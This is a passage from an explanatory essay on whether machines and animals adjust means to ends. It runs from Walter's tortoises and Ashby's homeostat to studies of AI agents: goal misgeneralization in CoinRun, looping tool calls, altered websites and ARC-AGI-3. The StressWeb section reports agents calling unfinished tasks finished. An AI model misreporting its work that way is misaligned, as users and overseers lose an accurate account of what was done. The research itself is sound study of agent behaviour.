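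Walter also reported that a tortoise danced in front of a mirror. Its headlamp went out whenever it detected a light, so the lamp's reflection made the lamp switch off, which removed the reflection and made the lamp switch on again. He thought a biologist who saw an animal do this could justifiably say that it recognised itself. In the surviving photograph, the candle on the tortoise's back was much brighter than its headlamp and never went out. The tortoise seems simply to have run at the reflection, bumped into the mirror and backed off, over and over.

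The tortoises were also unreliable. Holland found that one failed to avoid obstacles in a BBC newsreel, and that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot in which Elsie runs straight home. According to the Science Museum's *Tortoises and Turing*, the tortoises were rather unresponsive when Alan Turing saw them in 1951.

Walter designed the tortoises to recharge themselves. He put a battery charger inside a hutch with a 20-watt lamp. When a tortoise's battery was full, the bright lamp would repel it. As the battery ran down, the valves would amplify less, so the lamp would no longer repel the tortoise, and it would go in and recharge. Once the battery was full, the lamp would repel the tortoise again and it would leave.

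Holland found no record that this whole cycle ever worked. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) reports that nobody has seen it in a restored tortoise from 1951 or in modern replicas either, although they might only need some fine adjustment. The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and its replacement never got a charger. Walter expected most of his tortoises to "perish by the wayside" if left alone, using up their batteries looking for light or struggling with each other or with obstacles they could not move. A tortoise might also circle from one lamp to another of equal brightness until its battery ran out.

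Reflections also misled the tortoises. On its way to a distant candle, Elsie once spent some time chasing a reflection, in a polished fire-screen, of the candle it carried on its own back. Boden mentions a scientific meeting at which a tortoise kept approaching women's legs, presumably because their nylon stockings reflected the light.

Even a perfect hutch would have had the thermostat's weakness. A tortoise with a low battery would run up to any bright lamp, with or without a charger beside it. This behaviour served to keep the battery full, but light guided the tortoise. When it changed tactics at an obstacle, it was switching between built-in alternatives, which is the second grade. If an experimenter had swapped the wires to its light cell so that it turned away from every lamp, it would have kept turning away.

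### The homeostat

Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, built a machine that could recover from that kind of mistake. Ashby (1952) describes this machine, the homeostat, in *Design for a Brain*. It has four identical units, each with a magnet on a pivot. Each unit sends the other three an electric current that grows with the distance of its magnet from the centre, and these currents move the other magnets.

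1. Each unit has settings that decide how strongly an incoming current pushes its magnet, and in which direction.
2. If the settings of all four units suit each other, the magnets come to rest in the centre, and return there if someone pushes one aside.
3. If the settings don't suit each other, each movement provokes larger ones, and the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.
4. When a magnet is about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch in its unit moves on to the next of 25 positions, which changes that unit's settings.
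5. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet comes back within its limits.

The machine has four switches with 25 positions each, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers so that nobody could say he had built the answers in. The switches step through the values in order, whether or not the next one is likely to help.

Ashby then deliberately disrupted the machine. In the simplest trial, he reversed the connection that fed a single unit's output back into itself. The magnet kept moving away from the centre, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. With three units in a ring, he reversed the effect of the second on the third, and the machine settled only after it had reversed the effect of the first on the second, which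 cancelled out his change.

An ordinary autopilot keeps an aircraft level by moving the ailerons, the flaps on the wings that control roll. If a mechanic connects them the wrong way round, the autopilot responds to a slight roll by making it worse, and continues "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake at first, but the growing roll would trigger new settings until one of them levelled the plane. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. When its way of responding no longer returns it to balance, as a stable system's would in a suitable situation, it changes that way of responding until it finds one that works.

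The homeostat also coped with changes that Ashby had not thought of when he designed it. He joined two of the magnets with a thin glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, searched for new settings, and settled. But when he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings depended on the fibre.

Ashby could also train the homeostat. He pushed one unit's magnet and watched whether a second unit's magnet moved the opposite way. If it didn't, he "punished" the machine by forcing the third magnet to an extreme position, which made the machine switch to new settings. After two punishments the second magnet moved as he wanted, and it did so again in the next two tests.

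### What blind search costs

These experiments used one to three units, and most of them needed only a few new settings. To see what would happen in a larger machine, let *p* be the chance that a setting taken at random is stable. The average number of settings the machine must try is then

1/*p*

A single unit is stable whenever its setting is negative, so if half the settings are negative, the chance *p* that it is stable is ½. If each further variable halves that chance, a machine with *n* variables would need 2ⁿ trials on average.

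| Variables | Average number of trials | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | About 1 million | 12 days |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | About 4 × 10²² years |

The halving is only an assumption, and the true figure depends on how strongly the variables affect each other. But the same problem arises whenever each new variable multiplies the number of trials. Ashby stressed that an ultrastable machine is nevertheless easier to specify. An engineer stabilising a thousand variables by hand would have to adjust at least a thousand settings correctly, whereas the plan for an ultrastable machine needs only about six specifications. This saves the engineer's time because the machine does all the searching.

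The search is far shorter if the variables fall into separate groups. Twenty variables in five independent groups of four would need about 5 × 16 = 80 trials, even if the groups searched one after another. Similarly, a thief can open a combination lock much faster if each dial clicks at the right number than if the only signal is the lock opening when every dial is right. But the search is shortened this way only if each group keeps its solution while the others search.

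An animal can also save time by trying things in a sensible order. Ashby compared the homeostat with *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature that the zoologist Herbert Jennings had tested by letting grains of dye drift onto it. It usually bent aside first. If that failed, it reversed the current of water that brought its food, then shrank into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. The early responses took little effort, while the last meant building a new tube. This ordering doesn't fit Ashby's own definition of trial and error, in which each trial is merely different from the one before. *Stentor* seems closer to working through a short built-in list of responses.

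### Whether blind search adjusts means to an end

The homeostat passes James's test better than the tortoise does, because it reaches the same end by a means nobody had prepared for that obstacle. It tries new settings at random, but it keeps a setting because of its result, which is what the third grade, change through trial and error, requires. Hershberger's chicks also faced a reversed connection between action and result, and few coped with it for long.

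This is a very basic kind of trial and error, though. When Ashby reversed the single unit's connection for the second time, he restored the original arrangement, so the original setting would have worked again. But the machine had no record of that setting and had to search again. Further reversals would not have made it any faster, whereas an animal that learned from its successes should need fewer trials with practice.

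The homeostat also can't rule out a setting without trying it. A rat that has come to dislike a food can press the lever for it less often before the lever delivers any more, but the homeostat changes a bad setting only after a magnet has swung too far. In Ashby's aircraft, each wrong setting would let the plane roll further, and it might hit the ground before the right setting came up. A human pilot who realised the controls were reversed would move the stick the other way.

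## AI agents whose task changes

Ashby's homeostat could search for new settings as long as it ran. A neural network that plays a game usually stops learning when its training ends. If someone then changes the game, the network can adjust only as far as its training prepared it to.

### The coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them, to train a neural network to play the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network saw only the screen, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A computer generated the levels, so there was no single sequence of moves to memorise. But in every training level the coin was at the right-hand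 end, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the monsters and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They called this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to aim at something other than what it was rewarded for.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent and found that the coin had little influence on its behaviour. Across 50,000 levels with moved coins, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and dropping right. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it died or got stuck less often. In one level it repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in full view behind it. Armstrong's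 company was promoting its own remedy for the problem, but this comparison does not depend on the remedy.

A small change in the training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, new agents went for the moved coin far more often. Armstrong's figures suggest how weak the incentive was. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in about 45 per cent of the random levels, ignoring it costs

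0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009

or less than 1 per cent of the reward on offer. That was apparently enough to change what the network learned. In a maze game, however, the same cure worked more slowly. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept using the location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could hand control to a better-trained agent whenever it was unsure what to do. It mostly asked for help at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

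The researchers then trained two extra programs to decide when the agent should get help. The first used the screen image and triggered help in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second used only the agent's internal signals, and triggered help less often when the coin was present (6.1 per cent) than when it was absent (13.4 per cent). It relied on ledges, where coins often happened to be. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all.

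This evidence is indirect, because the second program might have missed information that was there. But it agrees with an earlier result from a network that Langosco and colleagues trained. One part of the network chose moves, and another, the critic, estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was on the screen.

### A wrong goal or a routine

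One could describe the CoinRun agent as pursuing the wrong goal, or as running a routine that used to end at a coin. The first description has some support, because the agent handled levels it had never seen and so was not replaying a fixed list of moves. To test what the wrong goal might be, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so it was not trying to reach the wall.

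But the critic gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall. If the network had a goal, the critic's estimates and the network's behaviour pointed to different ones. "Move right" is also an odd goal, since it can never be reached. A set of learned responses, such as running right and jumping at obstacles, would explain the same behaviour.

James's test could help decide between the descriptions. An experimenter could build a level where a barrier blocks the way right, and the only way past it is to go back left and climb over something. An agent that kept jumping at the barrier would be like the iron filings pressed against the card. If it turned back and found the way round, we would have more reason to say it had a goal.

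The maze agent comes closer to passing than the CoinRun agent. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. These mazes have only one route between any two places, so the route to the corner often leads away from it at first. An agent that only pushed up and right would soon have got stuck. "Pursuing the wrong goal" therefore seems a fair description of the maze agent, but a less convincing one of the CoinRun agent.

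Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it had to collect keys to open them. Keys were scarce in training. When Langosco and colleagues made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in a corner of the screen. Elsie the tortoise similarly chased the reflection of its own candle.

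Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to make the distinction exact. Take the path *τ* that a system follows, and compare two probabilities:

p_agent(*τ*) = Σ p(*τ* | goal) × p(goal)

p_device(*τ*) = Σ p(*τ* | rule) × p(rule)

The first measure adds up the probabilities that a system would take this path under each goal it might have. The second does the same for fixed rules that link each situation to a move. If the first is larger on average, the system counts as goal-directed.

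They tried this on a small grid. A system that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got lost when its starting point moved. The calculations quickly become unmanageable in larger environments, so there is no such figure for CoinRun. The result also depends on which goals and rules one considers likely at the start, which raises the question of whether anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

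### A record of failure that encourages repetition

A language-model agent has an advantage over the CoinRun network because it can read about its own mistakes. The model writes an action, such as a call to a calendar program. Other software, called the harness, carries out the call, adds the call and its result to a transcript, and returns the transcript to the model so that it can write the next action. If a call fails, the transcript includes the error message, so one would expect the model to be less likely to repeat the call.

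Gumaan found the opposite in small models in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026). The August 2026 study tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Each test started just before a faulty call and compared how likely the model was to write that call, a correct call or one of two other wrong calls. The faulty call's share averaged 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after the model had seen the call fail. The share after failure ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.88 for the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M.

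An observer would naturally say that the model had not understood the error message. Gumaan tested this by also showing each model a version of the transcript in which the harness answered the faulty call with a neutral acknowledgement. This splits the change into two parts:

copying = log P(call, after neutral reply) − log P(call, before the attempt)

reading = log P(call, after error message) − log P(call, after neutral reply)

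Copying measures how much the presence of a failed call in the transcript increases the model's tendency to repeat it, and reading measures how much the error message adds to that tendency. If the model made good use of the error message, reading would be strongly negative. For SmolLM2-135M, copying was 21.69 and reading was 2.23, so the error message made repetition slightly more likely. Gumaan suggests that this is because the message contains the tool's name and the argument again. When the models had to repair faulty Python programs, the error message made them less likely to repeat the faulty code, but copying was much stronger. Overall, copying accounted for 83 per cent of the effect.

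Other changes to the transcript fit this explanation. A longer, more helpful error message made no measurable difference. Quoting the failed call a second time inside the message made the model more likely to repeat it. When the same call had failed twice, the model was typically about 28 times as likely to write it again as after one failure. This is positive feedback, since each failure strengthens the tendency that caused it.

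The models repeated these calls in loops because language models tend to continue a text with strings it already contains. The loops look like habits, but a habit forms because an action has brought rewards in the past, and these calls had never worked.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 simulated office tasks, with up to six steps for each, to compare different remedies.

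| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
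| Prevented the model from writing the same call again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the ban together | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst choice, although it would make sense if the failed call itself caused the harm. The model always produced the most likely output, so it repeated its mistake when it got back the same transcript. Like a digger wasp that keeps no record of her earlier visits, it had no record of the failed attempt. A model whose output was partly random would be less likely to get stuck like this.

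The ban prevented repetition better than any other single remedy, but the model solved no more tasks with it. In one task, the model had to save the result of a calculation in a file. Under the ordinary harness, it made the same faulty call five times in a row. With the ban, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to the end. Its behaviour varied without bringing it closer to a solution, which is a good reason not to treat variation as a sign of adjustment.

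Telling the model not to repeat itself was the only remedy associated with an increase in solved tasks, from 10 to 14. The instruction's effect on repetition was too uncertain to explain the increase, and Gumaan did not attribute the increase to any cause because there were so few tasks.

Within each model family, larger models copied less. Gumaan could not test models above 1.7 billion parameters, so the study does not explain why much larger models get into loops.

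### Websites that stop working as usual

Larger models do get into loops. For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten imitation websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and gave eight commercial or open models 149 tasks to do on them. They then changed how the sites worked. The most damaging change made some buttons respond only to a double click. In one version a notice on the page explained this, and in the other a single click just selected the button. The table shows the percentage of checkpoints each model passed on the way to finishing its tasks.

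| Model | Normal site | Double click, with notice | Double click, no notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 38.3 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 39.4 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | 26.5 | 24.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 24.1 |
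| Human volunteers | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The volunteers, who were computer science students, averaged 7.7 steps without the notice and 7.0 on the normal site, so a button that needed two clicks gave them little trouble.

When there was no notice, 96 per cent of the models' runs included the same action at least twice in a row, and one run included the same action 92 times in a row. Bai and colleagues do not give repetition rates by model.

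The 96 per cent overstates the problem, because 58.4 per cent of runs on the normal sites also contained a repeated action, and trying a button again is often reasonable. In another version of the sites, each action failed at random with a probability of 0.35. The right response to a failure there was to repeat the action, and 83.2 per cent of runs did so. But five attempts in a row would all fail by chance only about once in 190 times (0.35⁵ ≈ 0.005), so a person would conclude well before the 92nd click that the button was not going to respond.

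The agents also reported unfinished tasks as finished, which removes the reason to try anything else. When buttons needed a double click, they reported finishing up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had.

An older benchmark, *Hell or High Water*, blocked agents more directly. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave agents questions that they could answer in at least two ways, using different functions from a library of 4,450. The researchers then disabled the first function an agent tried but left the other way open. Every model they tested did worse when this happened, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were strong models at the time. The models often identified the right function at first but then failed to pursue the alternative.

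### Noticing a loop without leaving it

An agent may not escape from a loop even if it notices the repetition. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game in which the player starts at one Wikipedia page and must reach another by clicking links. The models had 30 clicks and chose from up to 50 links at a time. On the hardest games, where the shortest route took seven or eight clicks, Gemini 3.1 did best, winning 29 per cent.

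Ziomek and colleagues counted a loop whenever a model visited a page more than once. Gemini 3 looped in 86 per cent of the hard games and won only 10 per cent of those, but it won every hard game in which it did not loop. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92 per cent of the hard games and won about 12 per cent of those. The paper also gives this last figure as 1 per cent, but only the higher figure fits the 18 per cent of hard games that Claude won overall. Winning after a loop was much more common in easy games, where Gemini 3 looped in 13 per cent and won 62 per cent of those.

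The researchers read the reasoning that these two models wrote in 18 games each. In nearly all the games with loops, the reasoning mentioned coming back to the same page, but the models often repeated the loop.

In one game, Gemini 3 repeated an unsuccessful choice before correcting it. It was trying to follow links from "Luminogram", a kind of photograph, to "Ionides", a family of art collectors in London. At the ninth step, it was on the page for the Parthenon and chose the link to Athens because that page would probably mention the British Museum. Six steps later, it was back at the Parthenon and chose Athens again for much the same reason. When it returned at the 26th step, it noted that Athens had led it in circles, chose Ephesus instead, and won.

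At that step, the model adjusted as James's Romeo does. It kept the same end but changed the means because the old means had failed, and it gave that failure as its reason. But it had been through the same page twice before without making this adjustment.

At each step, the prompt listed the pages the model had visited but not its earlier reasoning. The model had to choose again from almost the same information, which may be part of why it kept giving the same answer. A person who forgot their reasoning after each step might also keep choosing Athens. Gumaan's small model also repeated its answer when the harness deleted its failed attempts.

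### Games without instructions

If forgetting is part of the problem, agents should cope much better when they can keep their reasoning. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games designed to be unfamiliar. Players see a grid of coloured squares and are not told the rules or how to win. They have to find out what each action does, work out the aim, and apply this in later levels, which combine the same mechanisms in harder ways. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all the games, while in March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent.

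The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *Schema* (2026), an agent loses credit on a level if it uses more actions than a first-time human player, and the penalty grows with the square of the excess. An agent that takes twice as many actions gets about a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets about 1 per cent. So an agent that won by blindly trying everything, as the homeostat did, would get a very low score.

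Scores rose quickly during 2026:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models in March | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup before. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on it because the setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

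People have disagreed about which score to believe. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the 99.9 per cent as an achievement of the software around the model. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted score is just as relevant to whether a system adjusts its means to an end, because the system includes its memory. A person who could remember only what they had written down would also do worse at an unfamiliar game, and nobody would take that as their true level of ability.

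ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. The model described how each game worked as a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. The homeostat's search was very different, because one failed setting gave no clue about the next. The model's rules look like the first half of goal-directed action, which is knowing what each action brings, and the model learned them within the game.

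The models tested in StressWeb and LLM-WikiRace are all older than GPT-6 Astra, and given these results, it is unsafe to assume that newer models loop in the same way. The newest models may still loop on a real website, because a page that sometimes fails to load is harder to learn from than a game that always responds in the same way.

An ARC-AGI-3 game also makes failure obvious, because the level does not end until the player has won. A weak analysis in a written report produces no error message, so the model has to judge for itself whether the work is good enough. If it rates the work too highly, it will see nothing to fix. The thermostat beside the lamp similarly stopped heating too early because the lamp raised its reading.

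### Making an outcome worthless to an agent

Learning the rules of a new game shows that a model has learned what its actions do, but not that its choices depend on the result's value to it. Outcome devaluation tests for this dependence in rats. In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber proposed a version for language-model agents in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, but they have not yet run it.

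1. The experimenter rewards an agent for giving certain responses to certain cues. One copy gets a little of this training and an identical copy gets a lot.
2. One of the outcomes becomes worthless. The experimenter either sets its reward to zero in a separate phase without mentioning it, or simply tells the agent.
3. The agent meets the cues again, but gets no feedback, so it cannot learn from the test itself.

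An agent that has formed a habit should keep giving the trained response even after the outcome it earns has become worthless. AI agents have a great advantage over rats in this test because they can be copied exactly, so researchers can give one copy short training and another long training, whereas the same rat can't receive both.

Schulz and Scheuber designed their experiment to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. If the agent persists because its knowledge of outcomes is weak, it should persist after both short and long training, and should do badly when asked which response earns what. If it persists because a habit is too strong, it should do so only after long training, and its knowledge of outcomes should be intact.

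They warn that the agent's behaviour alone will give little evidence of whether it has formed a habit. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about habits, including descriptions of experiments like this one. A model might therefore imitate the habitual behaviour described in textbooks without having formed any habit.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest two checks. The first is to ask models from other companies to predict the result from a description of the experiment. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less anxious ones after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other companies predicted both changes for a human reader. The study's result therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxious state or made a good guess about what an anxious person would write. The second check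 is to describe the agent's training history to an untrained copy. If this "told copy" behaves the same way as the trained agent, the training may have added nothing beyond what a description can provide.

The most informative step would be to silence any separate pathway in the network that links the cue directly to the response. An agent held back by a strong habit should then start to respond to the change in value, while one with poor knowledge of outcomes should not. The words the agent reads would be the same in both cases, so its reading could not explain the difference. But this works only if the network has separate parts for habits and for knowledge of outcomes, and it may not.

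The objection about reading matters more for Schulz and Scheuber, who want to know whether a machine shares a process with human patients, than for deciding whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome. If an agent reads that an outcome has become worthless, works out which of its actions leads to it and stops taking that action, it has still used knowledge of an outcome to choose what to do. The students in de Wit's experiment also learned through words, when the experimenters told them that one wrist would get no more shocks.

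A tester has to rule out the possibility that an agent stops because the situation resembles a story in which people stop. Arbitrary links between actions and outcomes would help. An experimenter could give an agent two tools with meaningless names, one that earns red tokens and one that earns blue. After the agent had used both, the experimenter would tell it in a separate message that red tokens no longer counted. The agent would then choose between the tools without seeing any tokens. For half of the copies of the agent, the experimenter would swap which tool earned which colour. No text written before the experiment could indicate which tool to avoid, so an agent could reliably choose well only by combining what it had learned about the tools with the news about the tokens.

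An agent that passed would match the rats that pushed a lever left or right according to which food they still liked. There would still be doubt about what the agent wanted, if anything. Sickness changes how a rat reacts to the food itself, whereas the message about tokens changes only what the experimenter will count. The agent might want blue tokens or a high score, or it might have a trained tendency to do whatever its instructions favour. The experimenter could separate some of these explanations by also changing the value of the score, for example by telling the agent that nobody would use the results.

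Ordinary benchmarks can't settle these questions because they score the same outcome throughout. The CoinRun agent reliably reached the coin in training, although its internal state seems not to have represented the coin. ARC-AGI-3 is a far harder test because the rules change with every game, but the goal is always to win. An agent that would stop playing if winning became worthless gets the same score as one that would continue.

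## What success and failure under changed conditions prove

Many writers think that a failure can reveal what an animal or machine does not understand. Keijzer collected examples about the digger wasp. The philosopher Ruth Millikan wrote that the wasp does not seem to understand the purpose of what she is doing. Another writer, Fogel, compared her behaviour to a calculator adding 10 and 10, and a third, Stephan, thought that such wasps neither remember nor learn. The reasoning behind these remarks usually has three steps:

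1. The routine fails when conditions change.
2. A system that understood its goal would adjust.
3. So this system does not understand its goal.

The conclusion follows only if "fails" in the first step means "does not adjust", but it is possible to adjust and still fail. For example, a climber who tries three routes up a cliff and falls off all of them has failed despite adjusting twice.

It can also be hard to tell whether a routine has failed, because calling it a failure assumes a particular aim. When the wasp goes back down her burrow, she fails if the aim is to get the cricket inside quickly, but not if it is to make sure the tunnel is still clear.

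### Why an agent with a goal might not adjust

The second step is the weakest, because an agent can have a goal, and know how to reach it, without noticing that conditions have changed. Von Bülow's *Human Sphexishness* describes a horse that gets an electric shock through the floor under one hoof shortly after a bell rings. The horse learns to lift the hoof when it hears the bell, and keeps lifting it at the bell after the shocks have stopped. It may know exactly what lifting its hoof used to achieve, but it can't find out that the danger has passed because its hoof is never on the floor when a shock would come.

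An animal can also make a mistake because of something it has learned. A bird that has been sick after eating a poisonous monarch butterfly will avoid monarchs, and also viceroys, which look almost the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* treats viceroys as harmless, and on that view the bird misses a good meal. The philosopher Fred Dretske still counts the bird as minimally rational in both cases, because what it thinks about the butterfly explains what it does.

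Sometimes an agent knows what to do but can't bring itself to do it. Von Bülow imagines Otto, who is in love with Anna and wants to phone her to say so. Otto is "technically" capable of making the call, since he can dial a number and speak, but he is not "practically" capable of it, because he loses his nerve every time and never calls.

We could repair the second step by adding conditions. A system would probably adjust if it understood its goal, could tell that its routine no longer achieved that goal, and could do something else. A failure to adjust would then show only that at least one of these conditions was missing, and the system may still have understood its goal.

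The conclusion can also be too broad. People sneeze without planning to, but that doesn't show they can't plan other actions. The wasp's repeated visits are evidence about how she brings in prey, but they give little evidence about how a wasp of the same kind keeps track of nine nests, and even less about insects in general.

### How much a failure weighs

A failure can be evidence without being proof. Its strength depends on how often different kinds of system would fail the same test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mere routine fails a certain test 95 per cent of the time, and that a flexible agent, one that chooses its actions for their results, fails it 40 per cent of the time. A failure then favours "routine" by

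0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4 to 1

and a success favours "flexible" by

0.60 / 0.05 = 12 to 1

These ratios show how much a result should change one's confidence, so the final confidence also depends on the initial one. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should be about 70 per cent confident of a routine after a failure, and about 92 per cent confident of flexibility after a success. Someone who gave flexibility only a 10 per cent chance should lower that to about 4 per cent after a failure, or raise it to 57 per cent after a success.

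A success counts for more than a failure here because the routine hardly ever succeeds, while the flexible agent often fails. How often it fails depends on how unnatural the test is, as these invented figures show:

| Test | Routine fails | Flexible agent fails | A failure favours "routine" by | A success favours "flexible" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar kind of obstacle | 95% | 10% | 9.5 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
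| An unusual obstacle | 95% | 40% | 2.4 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| A situation unlike anything in the animal's life | 95% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Hershberger's reversed runway probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because nothing in his chicks' lives had prepared them for food that moved away as they approached it.

The ratio can be multiplied again each time an animal repeats its mistake only if the trials are independent. If they were, forty failures in a row would favour "routine" by about 10¹⁵ to 1. The wasp's trials may not be independent, since any good reason she has to check her burrow applies every time. In the extreme case, where an animal that fails once will always fail, forty failures are no stronger evidence than one. Testing forty wasps once each, from different colonies, would therefore be much more informative than testing one wasp forty times.

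### When a success has a simpler explanation

The figure of 12 to 1 also depends on which rivals to flexibility one has considered. Some routines include a fallback, like the spinal frog's use of its other leg. Suppose that one in five of the routines an animal might be running has a fallback that works half the time, and that the rest succeed 5 per cent of the time as before. The chance that a routine succeeds is now

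0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14

so a success favours flexibility by only 0.60/0.14, or about 4.3 to 1. If every routine had such a fallback, the ratio would be just 1.2 to 1.

Inherited routines can have fallbacks. Many male crickets stay silent near a singing male and try to intercept the females he attracts. Silence helps them avoid the predators and parasites that singing draws. If the singer disappears, a silent male may start to sing. An inherited rule that made singing depend on whether neighbours were singing could produce this switch without the cricket understanding why it works.

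*The minds of insects* (Webb, 2019) describes an impressive success for which a simpler explanation later emerged. Some ants find their way home by keeping track of how far and in which direction they have travelled, and also by remembering what their surroundings look like. Webb and colleagues moved ants to places where these two sources of information disagreed. The ants set off in a direction between the two that the sources indicated, and the weight they gave each source matched the best statistical estimate of its reliability.

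This might mean that ants keep track of how uncertain they are, or that they set the weights by using the distance home as a stand-in for uncertainty. The distance home could serve as a stand-in because these ants had walked out in fairly straight lines, so it was about the same as the length of the journey.

To separate the effect of distance from that of reliability, the researchers made some ants run around in a small area before release. This made their running record less reliable without changing the distance home. These ants chose the same direction as those that had not done the extra running, so they had apparently used the distance. Webb adds that few similar experiments on people had ruled out this kind of shortcut.

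### Escaping from loops

Hofstadter thought the important difference between the wasp and a person was the ability to notice repetition. He described the opposite of sphexishness as "a general sensitivity to patterns" (quoted by von Bülow) and treated it as a matter of degree. A scratched record repeats the same bar until somebody lifts the needle. A man may stop himself when he starts telling his friends a story for the second time that evening, yet never notice that he has the same argument with his brother every Christmas.

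However, an engineer could easily build a robot wasp that escaped the loop by pulling its cricket straight in after the fifth visit. It would outperform many real wasps without understanding anything. Hofstadter could reply that he asked for a general sensitivity, but the robot's counter detects only one kind of repetition. If someone blocked the burrow instead of moving the cricket, the counter would not help.

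Von Bülow thinks escaping a loop is interesting only if the organism has learned something and so lost the tendency that kept it there. By this standard, the Peckhams' wasp did not really escape, because she started the visits again each day. Repetition is also not always a mistake, since a healthy heart repeats the same beat all day.

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, Dennett used the wasp to describe people's fear that they may be sphexish too, with routines that are just harder to expose. He thought that humans differ from the wasp in degree, but by enough to have the kinds of free will worth wanting.

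But human loops can be quite unlike the wasp's. Von Bülow describes someone who believes that other people dislike him for some flaw, such as an ugly nose. Whenever someone treats him badly for no obvious reason, he blames the flaw, so each incident seems to confirm his belief. He is stuck because of this belief and how he interprets events, so his repetition doesn't show that he lacks beliefs.

Someone might object to Dennett that people can ask whether a reason is a good one, and that making a wasp's routine more flexible would never produce this ability. Dennett could answer that many small changes can add up to a new ability. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) explains autonomy with the engineer's idea of degrees of freedom, roughly the different ways a thing can vary. An old-fashioned alarm clock has three, including the time it shows, which its owner can reset.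 On this account, a wasp might itself control a few of the ways its behaviour could vary.

Waddell and Park (2025), in *Cognitive primitives of the insect brain*, propose something similar for biology. They want to break abilities such as reasoning and planning into basic operations and look for these in insects. This could show how reasoning evolved, but finding some of these operations in an insect would not show that it reasons, because it could lack others that reasoning requires.

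### Beliefs in thermostats and bees

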